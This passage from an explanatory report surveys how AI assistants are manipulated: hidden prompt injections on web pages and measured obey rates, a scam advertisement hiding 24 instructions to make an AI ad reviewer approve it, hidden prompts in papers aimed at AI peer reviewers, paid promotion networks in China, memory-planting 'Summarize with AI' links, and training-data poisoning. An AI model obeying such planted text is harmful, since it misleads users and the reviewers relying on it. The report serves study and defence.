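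The 1,521 instructions about reputation are the closest to the manipulation that Brindlemoor's owner has in mind. They include 1,040 that promote content or products, 502 that demand a positive review and 48 that promote a job candidate. Even if all 1,257 pages had come from Common Crawl, they would make up about one page per million. There are fewer people behind the instructions than pages, because one host accounts for 541 of the instructions. Each of those 541 presents its page as the authoritative source on its subject and tells the model to distrust all others.

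Two other findings partly reflect how the researchers searched. They sorted the instructions into 363 templates, each covering texts that differ only in details, and 54 of these templates account for 95% of the collection. They also found that 99% of the instructions try to replace the model's task outright. But a search for phrases about ignoring earlier instructions will mostly find instructions of that kind. A polite request for the model to mention a shop would probably not have matched any of the phrases.

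### How often models obeyed

For the 5,200 trials, Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 distinct instructions from the collection, each on its own page. They asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats and checked by hand whether the model had followed the instruction instead. The 8% mentioned earlier is the rate for the three smallest models on plain text. These are the averages for all 13, with the last column calculated from the other two:

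| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Run failed | Followed, as a share of completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all page code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| The full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

Structure does seem to help models resist hidden instructions, because removing the failed runs barely narrows the gap. Those runs could have contributed to it, since a model that produces no summary can't obey an instruction. HTML and full responses are long, and some pages exceeded a model's input limit. The code shows whether a sentence is in a comment or hidden from readers, whereas in plain text it looks like any other sentence.

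The two commercial models without public parameters, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed the instruction in 5 of 800 trials and flagged it in a quarter of their answers. In six of the 5,200 trials, a model flagged the instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

A very rough estimate from these figures suggests that hidden instructions affect a tiny share of AI-generated answers. If an assistant answered 100 million questions a day and read ten pages for each, it would read a billion pages. If those pages were drawn at random from the addresses in the study, about 8,000 would contain an instruction, and the assistant would follow about 310 of them at the plain-text rate of 3.9%. No more than about 1,050 of the pages would contain an instruction about reputation, and the assistant would follow about 40 of those. Real assistants don't pick pages at random,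 however, and the better models followed these instructions less often. The trials also tested only summaries, so an agent that can send email or spend money might behave differently.

### Scans by Google and two security companies

Google scanned several monthly releases of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, and published the results in April 2026. Its researchers searched for phrases common in hidden instructions, used Gemini to flag matches that looked out of place in their documents, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, requests to add context to summaries, attempts to keep AI systems away, and promotion, including one elaborate instruction that a marketing tool had apparently generated. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading. The researchers also found attempts at theft and destruction, but these were mostly crude, and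 many looked like experiments by individual site owners.

Google's best-known finding is that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Differences in the size of the releases could also explain part of it. Google counts only data theft and file destruction as "malicious" and puts promotion in a separate category, so the 32% seems to leave out attempts to influence recommendations.

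A month earlier, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had described a dozen live cases and broken down what its own monitoring had detected by aim. The most common aim was irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by destroying data at 14.2%. Promotion through search made up 8.1%, close to the 10% of instructions in Khodayari and colleagues' collection that concerned reputation. Unauthorised payments made up 6.2%. For attempts to get past AI moderation, the report gives 9.5% in its text and 5.5% in a chart. It doesn't give the number of cases behind the percentages, so they are of little use for estimating how common such instructions are.

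Palo Alto Networks rates severity by what the attacker intended rather than what happened, so a comment instructing AI systems to delete their database ranks as critical, even though a model that can only summarise pages has no database to delete. One case in the second-highest category impersonates a betting company. Visible text at the bottom of the page presents the site as the company's official one in India and the only one to trust. This is close to planted content and could mislead a customer or a search engine as easily as a model.

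*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, 2026), a report from another security company, Forcepoint, analyses ten live pages. One contains step-by-step instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal. The Palo Alto Networks report includes the same page, so adding the two companies' cases together would count it twice. Neither report shows that anyone's assistant made the payment.

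Sewani infers organised tooling from the templates that unrelated sites have in common. Khodayari and colleagues also found a lot of reuse, but they point out that it doesn't prove coordination. The most common template in their collection, the request for random numbers, appears on 373 hosts, and site owners could have copied it from one another. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint reports and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

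Sewani sometimes assumes deceptive intent where the evidence is ambiguous. The page described as the most technically sophisticated is labeled "AI funnies" in its code. Sewani takes the label for a disguise, but it could equally be accurate. Sewani also describes a site with a hidden instruction to send readers elsewhere, ending with a command to stop, and calls this one of the most widespread patterns on the web. Khodayari and colleagues found a template with the same ending 1,262 times, all on one host. The pattern may be frequent mainly because one site repeats it on hundreds of pages.

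Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint both sell protection against such pages, which gives them a reason to present experiments and jokes as threats. That doesn't make the cases false, since outsiders could visit the pages to check them.

### An advertisement with 24 hidden instructions

The most convincing case of attempted fraud in these reports is a page selling "military glasses". Palo Alto Networks first reported the page in December 2025 and calls it a scam. Visitors see a product description, invented customer comments and a button for a special discount. Clicking the discount button reveals a "Buy Now" button, which leads to a checkout on another site.

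The page's code also contains 24 attempts to instruct an AI system that reviews advertisements. They present the advertisement as already checked by a compliance team and tell the system to approve it. The builder hid them in many ways, such as making text too small to see, encoding it, repeating it in several languages, or having a script add it after the page had loaded. One attempt imitates the end of the reviewer's data and supplies a verdict of "approved". The code labels the methods as numbered layers, which suggests the builder worked through a list.

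This is evasion by means of indirect prompt injection. The target is a text generator used as a filter, and its correct output is "reject". To fool an ordinary classifier, Brindlemoor's owner had to blur the stolen logo and reword the discount claim, which could have made the advertisement less persuasive. Here, the hidden text doesn't change the offer the shopper sees.

Using 24 versions makes sense for someone who doesn't know how the reviewing system reads a page. One system may drop invisible text but decode encoded text, while another does the opposite. If each version independently had a 1% chance of working, at least one would work 21% of the time:

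1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.21

Hidden commands repeated on a page are unlikely to succeed or fail independently, because a model trained to ignore one will probably ignore the others. Repetition also makes the page much easier for a scanner to detect.

Palo Alto Networks describes the case in a heading as the first real-world "bypass" of AI advertising review, but states in the text that it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed system. Confirming one from outside would be difficult because, even if the advertisement ran, the AI reviewer might have followed the hidden text or might have failed to recognise the scam. An investigator would have to submit the same page without the hidden text and compare the verdicts.

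### Instructions to AI reviewers of scientific papers

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 preprints on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The instructions were in white text or tiny letters. The preprints' authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science (Crouse, 2025, *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments*). Smithsonian Magazine reported that Nature found 18 such preprints soon afterwards, by authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries.

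In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), Lin also lists 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts. Ten of the prompts ask for a positive review, three ask the model to recommend acceptance, two do both, and one lists strengths the review should praise. The three counts cover the same site at about the same time, so they probably overlap heavily.

The Decoder's *Researchers hide prompts in scientific papers to sway AI-powered peer review* mentions a second motive, catching reviewers who let a model do their work. Peer review rules generally forbid such use of models, as Crouse notes. But an instruction to write only praise is a poor way to catch these reviewers, because an enthusiastic review doesn't prove that a machine wrote it. A request for an odd phrase would work better, and it wouldn't benefit the author if nobody noticed.

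Whether the instructions help depends on how generous the AI reviewer already is. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that, across 1,441 papers, an instruction to be positive and leave out negatives raised the average rating by about 0.35, to 7.21. The effect varied with where the instruction appeared in the document. The reviews discussed nearly the same strengths and weaknesses as before, so an editor would have trouble spotting the manipulation from the points they raised.

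Keuper found a stronger effect in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025), where very simple hidden instructions could largely determine the outcome. He also found that AI reviewers wrote mostly positive reviews without any instruction, so an author had little need to add one. That tendency may also explain the small gain in the other test, where ratings started near 7 and had limited room to rise.

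Authors can also raise AI reviewers' ratings without a hidden instruction. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of this research, cites an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. That is slightly more than the 0.35 from a hidden instruction, but the two tests differ too much for a close comparison. The survey also describes BadScientist, a project in which AI agents wrote papers without doing any experiments and AI reviewers still assessed some of them favourably.

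Keuper suggests removing hidden text when software converts a manuscript for the model. That would deal with white or tiny letters. But *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) uses an altered font, so that a human sees ordinary words where the software reads an instruction. A filter that checks only colour and size would miss this instruction.

An instruction hidden in a paper is much more likely to reach a model than one hidden on a website. A web page has to appear in the search results, but a reviewer who uses a model will give it the manuscript directly, so r in the earlier formula is close to 1. The same is true of an advertisement sent for approval and a résumé sent to an employer. People should therefore be most tempted to hide instructions in documents they submit for a decision, and most of those never appear on the public web.

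### What a search for known phrases misses

The largest resulting gap is private documents. The 17 papers were found because their authors had also posted them publicly. Web scans cannot reach manuscripts that exist only in a journal's submission system, or the résumés and emails that companies receive. Khodayari and colleagues found just 48 instructions promoting job candidates, on 23 hosts, but that count covers only web pages.

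Common Crawl also misses most social media because it skips sites that require a login or forbid automated copying. Google has put off studying those platforms. A site can also show an instruction only to visitors it identifies as AI agents and serve a clean page to everyone else, including Common Crawl.

Another limit is that Khodayari and colleagues searched for English phrases from known attacks, so they could have missed instructions in other languages, in images or in new forms. They call their results a lower bound for this reason. Phrase searches would also have trouble detecting "Summarize with AI" buttons, which place a company's instruction in the user's own message to the assistant. The October 2025 pages are more than a year old, so the count excludes any instructions added since.

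Planted content is harder still to count, because it contains no instruction to search for. In the SearchGEO experiment, invented pages that supported one another succeeded far more often than hidden instructions, so a scan for phrases would miss the more effective attack. Telling a planted review from an honest one usually requires information that isn't on the page, such as who wrote it and who paid. The Chinese television programme that prompted the FORGE benchmark got that information by investigating the companies that sold the service.

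## Paid promotion aimed at AI answers

On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, presented a fictitious smart wristband called the Apollo-9 on its annual consumer-rights show. The wristband supposedly had quantum-entanglement sensors and could measure blood sugar without breaking the skin. At CCTV's request, an industry insider had promoted it with reviews by made-up customers and experts, using the Liqing GEO Optimization System, software sold openly on a Chinese shopping site. According to *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026), two mainstream AI models began recommending the wristband within hours after more than a dozen articles were uploaded. But according to *AI Poisoning* (China Media Project, 2026), only one chatbot recommended it within hours, and several platforms did so three days later.

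The wristband case is in one respect stronger evidence than the hot-dog article or the paperweight company, because the question was about smart wearables in general, a subject with many genuine pages. But the published accounts don't say how many questions were asked or how many answers left the wristband out, so the success rate can't be calculated. ByteDance said that its chatbot, Doubao, was unaffected by such systems. Alibaba said that they did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Even if that is true, planted content could still affect Qwen's answers, because it works through retrieval.

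China Media Project describes the trade as embedding hidden instructions, but the demonstration relied on planted fake articles and reviews. China Media Project also reports that a three-month subscription costs 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and that it guaranteed a top-three place on any AI platform.

### From two purchased articles to 1,985 accounts

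The broadcast showed that anyone could buy such a service, but not how much promotion the sellers publish. To measure that, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*, first ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. The researchers know that these two articles were paid for, but they only inferred this about the others in the study.

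The inference relies on the fact that a promotional article has to name its client. The researchers collected the other articles from the two accounts, had a language model pick out the names of likely clients, and searched for those names to find more accounts. They then repeated the process with the new accounts. Ordinary writers also mention brands, so an account had to meet a membership rule. It had to have published something in 2025 or later and show at least one of three signs of coordination:

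- It posts for at least two clients.
- It shares an identical or very similar title with another account that posts for the same client.
- It posts about a client within a day of at least two other accounts that do so.

The rule matched 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms: Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles; Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform; and 360kuai, owned by the search company Qihoo 360. The researchers collected articles from 2,016 of them and excluded 31 genuine news outlets, leaving 1,985 accounts to analyse.

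To test the rule, an annotator labelled 72 Bilibili accounts without seeing the three signals. The annotator judged that 92.3% of the accounts the rule accepted belonged to the network (its precision), and the rule found 92.3% of the accounts that belonged (its recall). But the sample contained 65 network accounts and only seven ordinary ones, so accepting every account would have given a precision of 90.3% and a recall of 100%. The rule wrongly accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts. The test suggests that the rule misses few network accounts, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small to show how well it excludes ordinary ones. For example, a hobbyist who reviewed two of the clients' products would pass the rule's first test.

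The count of 466,357 promotional articles, which the researchers call placements, is also an estimate. Only 11% name an identified client in the title. The researchers classified the others by title format, with a trained text classifier, or from the account's history. A human annotator agreed with the label on 89% of 153 articles. Some of the 466,357 are therefore probably not paid promotion, but the crawl also missed accounts. The researchers estimate that it found about 66% of the Bilibili accounts this kind of search could reach.

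The evidence that many of the accounts work together is stronger. For the typical lesser-known client on Bilibili, 61.5% of the weeks in which an account was active overlapped with another account's posts about the same client. When the researchers shifted each account's schedule at random, the overlap was 29.4%. After they excluded accounts that had qualified only by posting on the same day as others, a similar number of clients still showed more overlap than chance would explain. Articles also moved quickly between platforms. Bilibili titles reappeared on Baijiahao 1,394 times, 49% of them within an hour. In one pair of accounts, 16 of the second account's 17 articles had the same titles as articles on the first, with a median delay of half a minute.

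### What the network promotes

Earlier studies of Chinese search spam found mostly gambling, counterfeit goods and unlicensed pharmacies. In this network, 96% of placements for lesser-known clients promote ordinary goods and services:

| Industry | Share of placements | Examples of clients |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | 36% | Bicycles, dehumidifiers, cat food |
| Health | 17% | Liver pills, a clinic for traditional Chinese medicine |
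| Finance | 14% | Lending, cryptocurrency |
| Beauty | 13% | Cosmetic surgery, face masks |
| Education | 13% | Exam preparation, children's books |

The 96% partly reflects how the researchers chose their sample. They started from a vendor that sells openly to businesses, and they excluded 335 accounts that they judged to be a separate operation, which mostly advertised fake customer service numbers.

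Health and finance make up nearly a third of the placements, and bad advice in those fields can do far more harm than bad advice about a bicycle. One page that an assistant cited ranked a quercetin supplement first and claimed that its "lung-clearing effect" was 87% ahead of its rivals. Another advised patients to choose a liver pill with clear clinical data, named the client as an example, and urged them to keep taking it.

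Many placements are ranked lists or buying guides with titles such as "which brand of liver-support tablets is best". Such articles rose from 16% of placements on the main group of Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants were adding web search. The accounts have few followers (the median on Bilibili is nine), so their articles depend on search engines and assistants to reach readers.

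The vendors also use the method to promote themselves. Since 2025, 264 accounts have published 2,628 placements advertising GEO services. When Tang and colleagues asked assistants to recommend a GEO vendor, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that the network promotes.

### How much of what assistants cite comes from the network

In October 2026 the researchers asked nine AI assistants nine shopping questions, such as which brand of road bike is best. They asked each assistant each question three times, except for one assistant whose usage limits meant fewer runs. The researchers were able to retrieve 1,580 different pages that the answers cited.

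The researchers counted the network's pages at three levels of strictness. If the shop Brindlemoor were a client, the strict count would include an article about it on a network account. The extended count would add pages with matching titles or bylines, such as a copy of that article on a news portal. The broad count would add any page that names the client, including a magazine's honest review.

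| Level | All nine assistants | Wenxin (Baidu) | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4.5% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Extended | 7.2% | 22% | 0% | 2% |
| Broad | 20% | 38% | 16% | 5% |

The strict figure is probably too low, because it misses copies on sites the researchers didn't crawl. The broad figure includes genuine coverage, so it is too high. Tang and colleagues say all nine assistants cite pages attributable to the network, but for ChatGPT this is true only by the broad measure.

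Most of the strict total comes from Wenxin, which cited roughly 60 of the 71 or so pages by network accounts. The strict share for the other eight assistants was only about 1%. Baidu runs both Wenxin and Baijiahao, and 27% of Wenxin's citations in this test were to Baijiahao. A page on Baijiahao can benefit from the platform's standing even though no editor has checked it.

The researchers also chose questions that the network's articles were written to answer, so the range of 4.5% to 20% applies to product categories in which the network was active. The share across everything people ask would be much lower. The researchers tested ChatGPT through a programming interface, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are far older than the models in use in late 2026. They couldn't test Doubao because it blocks access from outside mainland China.

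### Why the naming rate doesn't measure an effect

A citation doesn't mean the assistant recommended the client. In a second test, Tang and colleagues took 14 clients with sustained campaigns and asked eight assistants one question about each client's category, three times. Of the 334 answers, 52% named the client and 68% named a leading brand from outside the network.

Nobody knows how often the answers would have named these clients without the paid articles, so the results don't show that such articles bring a little-known brand most of the way to the level of a market leader. Some of the clients have genuine press coverage, and a decent bicycle maker might appear in half of the answers anyway. Measuring the effect of the articles would require a comparison with similar brands that bought none, not with market leaders. The gap between 52% and 68% could also be chance, since it comes from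 only 14 questions.

The researchers found no relationship between how many articles a client published and how often it appeared in answers. Nor did they find one among 40 further clients with very different numbers of placements. The articles could still be effective if the first few produce the whole effect. The product category mattered much more. Answers named the client at least 79% of the time in five categories, including exam preparation, and at most 17% of the time in four, including cat food. CGTN (2026), the broadcaster's English-language channel, had told viewers that companies could pay to make almost any product prominent in AI answers, but these results were far less consistent.

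In the first test, answers named the client 59% of the time when they cited a page that named it, and 15% of the time otherwise. The pages may have influenced the answers, but a well-known brand could also tend to turn up in both. The paper's abstract says the work demonstrates the "effectiveness" of such placements, while the body describes the results as associations, which is all the design can support. To measure an effect, researchers could buy articles for a random half of a set of similar products and compare the answers about both halves before and after.

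The most suggestive case concerns a bicycle brand that 188 accounts have named in 1,185 placements since June 2024. Many of the placements present a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers as traditional, with the client as king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers, and Gemini repeated it from an article by a network account. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. An invented hierarchy is easier to trace than ordinary praise, but one of the pages Wenxin cited was on a car website outside the researchers' map of the network, and they couldn't tell which page had copied the other.

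When the researchers asked whether a stock-advice firm that the network promotes was reliable, 19 of 25 answers still mentioned a regulatory penalty against the firm, although some answers cited network articles defending it.

### What changed after the broadcast

The day after the broadcast, China's market regulator promised to investigate the violations the show had exposed (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches*). On 30 April, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI (Xinhua, 2026, *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production*). The campaign notice, as translated by gmt8press, lists malicious marketing through GEO as a form of "AI data poisoning". The internet regulator repeated that description in a bulletin on 2 September.

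The campaign also has a political side. China Media Project points out that officials discuss AI poisoning together with "value infiltration", a phrase associated with hostile foreign influence, and that the government, while concerned for consumers, also controls the output of Chinese models.

The number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall after the broadcast, but the articles changed. CCTV had used ranked lists as its main example. On the main Bilibili accounts, the share of placements with rankings in the title fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while the share with titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. Vendors also changed how they described their services. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a report in the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), found that companies that used to offer to influence AI answers now sold "source management" and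 more accurate recognition of a brand.

The bicycle brand's campaign kept using rankings until the end of August. In the first days of September, 71 of 80 new placements took other forms, mainly corrections that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the client's "real" standing. The most effective false account in the paperweight test had also posed as a correction. The switch coincided with the September bulletin, but Tang and colleagues can't show that the bulletin caused it.

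In June 2026, officials in Beijing's Chaoyang district also fined a vendor, Baifu Technology, 50,000 yuan (about $7,200), according to 每日经济新闻's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (2026). The company had published invented figures about itself, including a 49% market share, and had hung six fake award plaques in its lobby. It used AI tools to write articles for clients and paid media brokers to publish them, without checking whether the claims were true. Its contracts set a target of a place in the top three or five. If brokers like these serve several vendors, the accounts that Tang and colleagues treat as one network may belong to more than one business.

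IT之家's *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款* (2026) reported in October that a small vendor in Shenzhen was also fined 50,000 yuan for mass-producing false rankings. Each fine was about one and a half times the price of the most expensive three-month subscription after the broadcast, so it is unlikely to put a busy vendor out of business.

### Rules from search companies and the industry

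On 17 October 2026 DeepSeek announced that it was opening its own search service to developers and would filter out GEO manipulation and low-quality AI-generated content. In *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信*, a commentary on the announcement, 寻空 (2026) notes that promising a filter does not mean the service can recognise every manipulated page. Google had already said in May that its spam policies cover generated answers, which gives it grounds to act against pages designed to manipulate them.

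Elsewhere, rules older than GEO could cover some of the same conduct. A US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned fake reviews since October 2024, and EU law forbids companies to pay for editorial content that promotes a product unless they make the payment clear.

Chinese marketers and media organisations have also written voluntary rules. More than 40 bodies backed an initiative for responsible GEO in April, and a "red book" of prohibited practices followed in June (范, 2026, *影响AI答案的红线在哪？*). The newspaper that published this account also runs the think tank that started the initiative, and its partner on the red book works in the GEO business, so both benefit if companies see some GEO as respectable. Other voluntary standards cover contracts, pricing and the measurement of results (Pentzek, 2026, *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*).

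A standard for measuring results would be useful. According to the Beijing Youth Daily, vendors usually try to prove that a campaign worked by asking an assistant the same question before and after it, and showing that only the second answer mentions the client. But a vendor who keeps asking will sometimes get the desired answer even if the campaign had no effect.

Tang and colleagues recommend examining accounts rather than articles when filtering. The wording of the placements changed within months of the broadcast, but the shared titles and synchronised posting continued. An assistant could also count a group of coordinated pages as one source, so that many pages by one author wouldn't outweigh honest pages.

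### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

Some companies try to get their promotion into an assistant's memory instead of its search results. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that businesses were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Each button is a link that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, to summarize the page and then to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. As in the medical experiment, the model receives the instruction as the user's own, but here the company only needs the user to click a link and doesn't need control of the user's software.

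Microsoft's researchers looked at AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were all legitimate businesses in 14 industries, including health, finance and law, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts were written to save whole passages of marketing copy to the AI assistant's memory. Free software for adding such buttons to a website was already available and was marketed as a growth hack.

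These numbers count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any later recommendation changed. It does show an assistant's saved memories listing a site as a trusted source after a click, but the website in that illustration is invented. The report's example of an executive who commits millions to the wrong supplier is also hypothetical. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

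Microsoft calls the technique widespread, but the report doesn't give the number of links the researchers examined, so the 31 companies could be a large or tiny share of those using such buttons. The count also leaves out buttons whose links never appeared in an email. Microsoft sells security products, and the report includes instructions for using them to search for these links.

### Where promotion becomes deception

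Businesses have good reasons to want a place in AI answers. Wang Dingtao, who works for a digital-media industry association in Beijing, told the Beijing Youth Daily that smaller brands can't afford to advertise on the big platforms and that assistants seldom find them unaided. Fractl's experiment supports the second point. *Mandatory lessons* (Li, 2026) argues that businesses now have to learn GEO. A tool shop that publishes clear prices and specifications helps shoppers as well as itself, even if it chooses the wording with an assistant in mind.

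"Every business loves it," the head of one GEO company told CCTV, adding that clients poison AI answers themselves while hoping their rivals won't. A company that refuses to do this may lose customers to those that do, which is an argument for rules that apply to everyone. Wang also says that makers of health products and cosmetics are especially keen on GEO because profit margins are high and industry standards are immature. The argument that GEO helps small brands is weakest for these products, since a shopper can't easily check whether a liver pill works.

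The competition-law scholars 陈 and 朱 (2026), in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, argue that ordinary GEO is legal in China and that publishing something many times doesn't make it unlawful. They would judge it by whether the content is true, whether the company spread it by fair means, whether readers can recognise it as advertising, and whether it misleads them. Invented rankings and ratings are the easiest to call unlawful. Under existing Chinese law, they write, a regulator doesn't necessarily have to prove that an assistant repeated the claim or that anyone believed it. To accuse a company of disrupting the AI service itself, however, the regulator would need more than one bad answer. It would need repeated tests over time and records of what the company published.

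Accurate paid articles are harder to judge. Tang and colleagues follow China's advertising law, which requires advertising to be identifiable, so they regard an unlabelled paid article as covert advertising even if every word is true. This standard is easier to apply than Li and colleagues' test of intent, because an investigator can often find out who paid for an article and whether the article discloses the payment. A shop that pays for praise of its drills on twenty accounts with names like news outlets misleads readers about how many people hold that opinion, even if the drills are excellent, whereas anyone can see who is speaking when the shop rewrites its own product page.

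Labelling a paid article may not be enough when readers get its content through an AI assistant. A shop can label the article properly, but if the assistant cites it without mentioning the label, the shopper sees an advertisement as independent advice. The shop has been honest in that case, and only the assistant's operator can correct the answer, by having the assistant mention the label. 陈 and 朱 suggest that an AI provider's responsibility for what its assistant cites should depend partly on how much control it had, and that the provider should be neither automatically liable for everything nor automatically exempt.

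## Propaganda and falsehood in training data

The Chinese vendors' articles can affect an answer only if an assistant finds them in a search, whereas training data can affect a model's answers even when it doesn't search. Much of the concern is about state propaganda. Some researchers suspect that pro-Russian websites publish in huge volumes so that language models will absorb or retrieve their claims, an alleged practice known as LLM grooming.

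### From a web page to a model's parameters

Developers take much of their training text from web crawls such as Common Crawl, the archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched for hidden instructions. A crawler saves each page's code, a program extracts the text, and filters discard most of the pages. The developer then trains the model to predict each token in the remaining documents from the tokens before it. Training on a document makes the model slightly more likely to produce that document's wording, and if a passage appears often enough in the training data, the model can learn to reproduce it word for word.

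Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would survive this process. They studied reader comments, which strangers can add to pages they don't own. To avoid posting anything on real websites, they took saved pages from Common Crawl and replaced the existing comments with short planted texts. They then put the pages through the extraction tool and filters behind Dolma 3, a public training dataset:

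| Step | Share that gets through | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has reader comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

An attacker who tried every page in the crawl would therefore get text into the training data through about one page in 750. Pages with planted text survived filtering only slightly less often than pages with their original comments (5.5% against 7.2%), probably because the filters judge whole documents and a short comment hardly changes a long page. The estimate could be too high, since a saved page doesn't show whether the site blocks automated comments. It also applies to one set of filters, and other developers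 use different ones.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested this step and found that it removed nonsense strings and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

### Harder to undo than a bad search result

When a search assistant repeats a false page, its operator can block the site so that later answers don't draw on it. The operator can't remove the page from a trained model in the same way, because what the model learned from it is spread across parameters that also store everything else. According to *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 study by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council think tank, the only fix is to retrain the whole model, which is extremely expensive.

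Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested two remedies that require fewer resources. They trained models on false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Then they measured which capital each model preferred when asked directly, and whether its knowledge was still good enough for a simple game. In the game, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions about where a country's capital is, and a fixed rule uses the answers to pick one of eight city cards.

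The first remedy, further training on text that left out the affected countries, didn't work. In one test, the number of prompts that produced the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. The second remedy, training on the true statements, corrected the direct answers. In one set of runs, the models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons afterwards, but only 10.8% of their games ended on the right card, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same corrective training.

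In those runs, the false statements had completely replaced the true ones. On the web, false claims usually appear alongside true ones. When Tian and Rizoiu mixed the two, the corrected models still picked the right card in 82.7% of games, with no consistent gap between them and models that had seen only true statements, so full retraining may not be the only remedy. But a developer who checks a correction only by asking the direct question could easily think it worked when it didn't.

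### Pravda pages in a public crawl

DFRLab searched the web archive Common Crawl for material from several propaganda operations. The largest was the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of items. By November 2025 the archive held about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site, up from 37 a year earlier. The site grew much faster than its archived portion. Even if a single monthly release of about two billion pages had contained all 40,000, they would have made up only 0.002% of it.

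The researchers used a text-completion test to find out whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta, had been trained on such pages. A base model has been through only the first stage of training, so it continues a text instead of answering questions about it. The researchers entered the opening sentence of a known article and compared the model's continuation with the original. A long word-for-word match almost never happens by chance, so it is good evidence that the training data included the article or a copy of it. The lack of a match is weaker evidence that the article was absent, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

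| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Completion test |
|---|---|---|
| English Pravda site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Not feasible, since most of the content is newer than the model |
| January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| A site run by Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Not reproduced |
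| News pages of Glassbridge, a network run by Chinese PR firms | Pages without their text | Not reproduced |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Pages with their text | One about a Chinese state documentary reproduced almost word for word |

The text of the Glassbridge news pages stayed out of Common Crawl because a script loads it after the page opens, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts. Graf and colleagues found that automatically placed advertisements stay out of training text for much the same reason. Whether crawlers collect an influence operation's text can therefore depend on how its website happens to be built.

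DFRLab's study shows that propaganda is in a public crawl and that one large model memorised at least two pieces of state media content. This is narrower than its conclusion that language models' training data "has already been compromised". DFRLab acknowledges that developers filter a crawl before using it, and the Doppelgänger result suggests that thousands of archived pages may leave no detectable trace in a model. No evidence yet connects the Pravda network's archived pages to a model, because Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023. Llama 3.1 may have learned the RT article and the press release from copies on other sites.

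A model can also recite a text without adopting its claims. Giving a base model the first sentence of an RT article prompts it to continue as RT would, and the same model might just as readily complete an article that debunks the story. To show an effect on answers, researchers would have to ask the model ordinary questions about the laboratories and compare its answers with those of a model trained without the RT material. That would be very expensive for a model of this size.

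### What 250 documents can do

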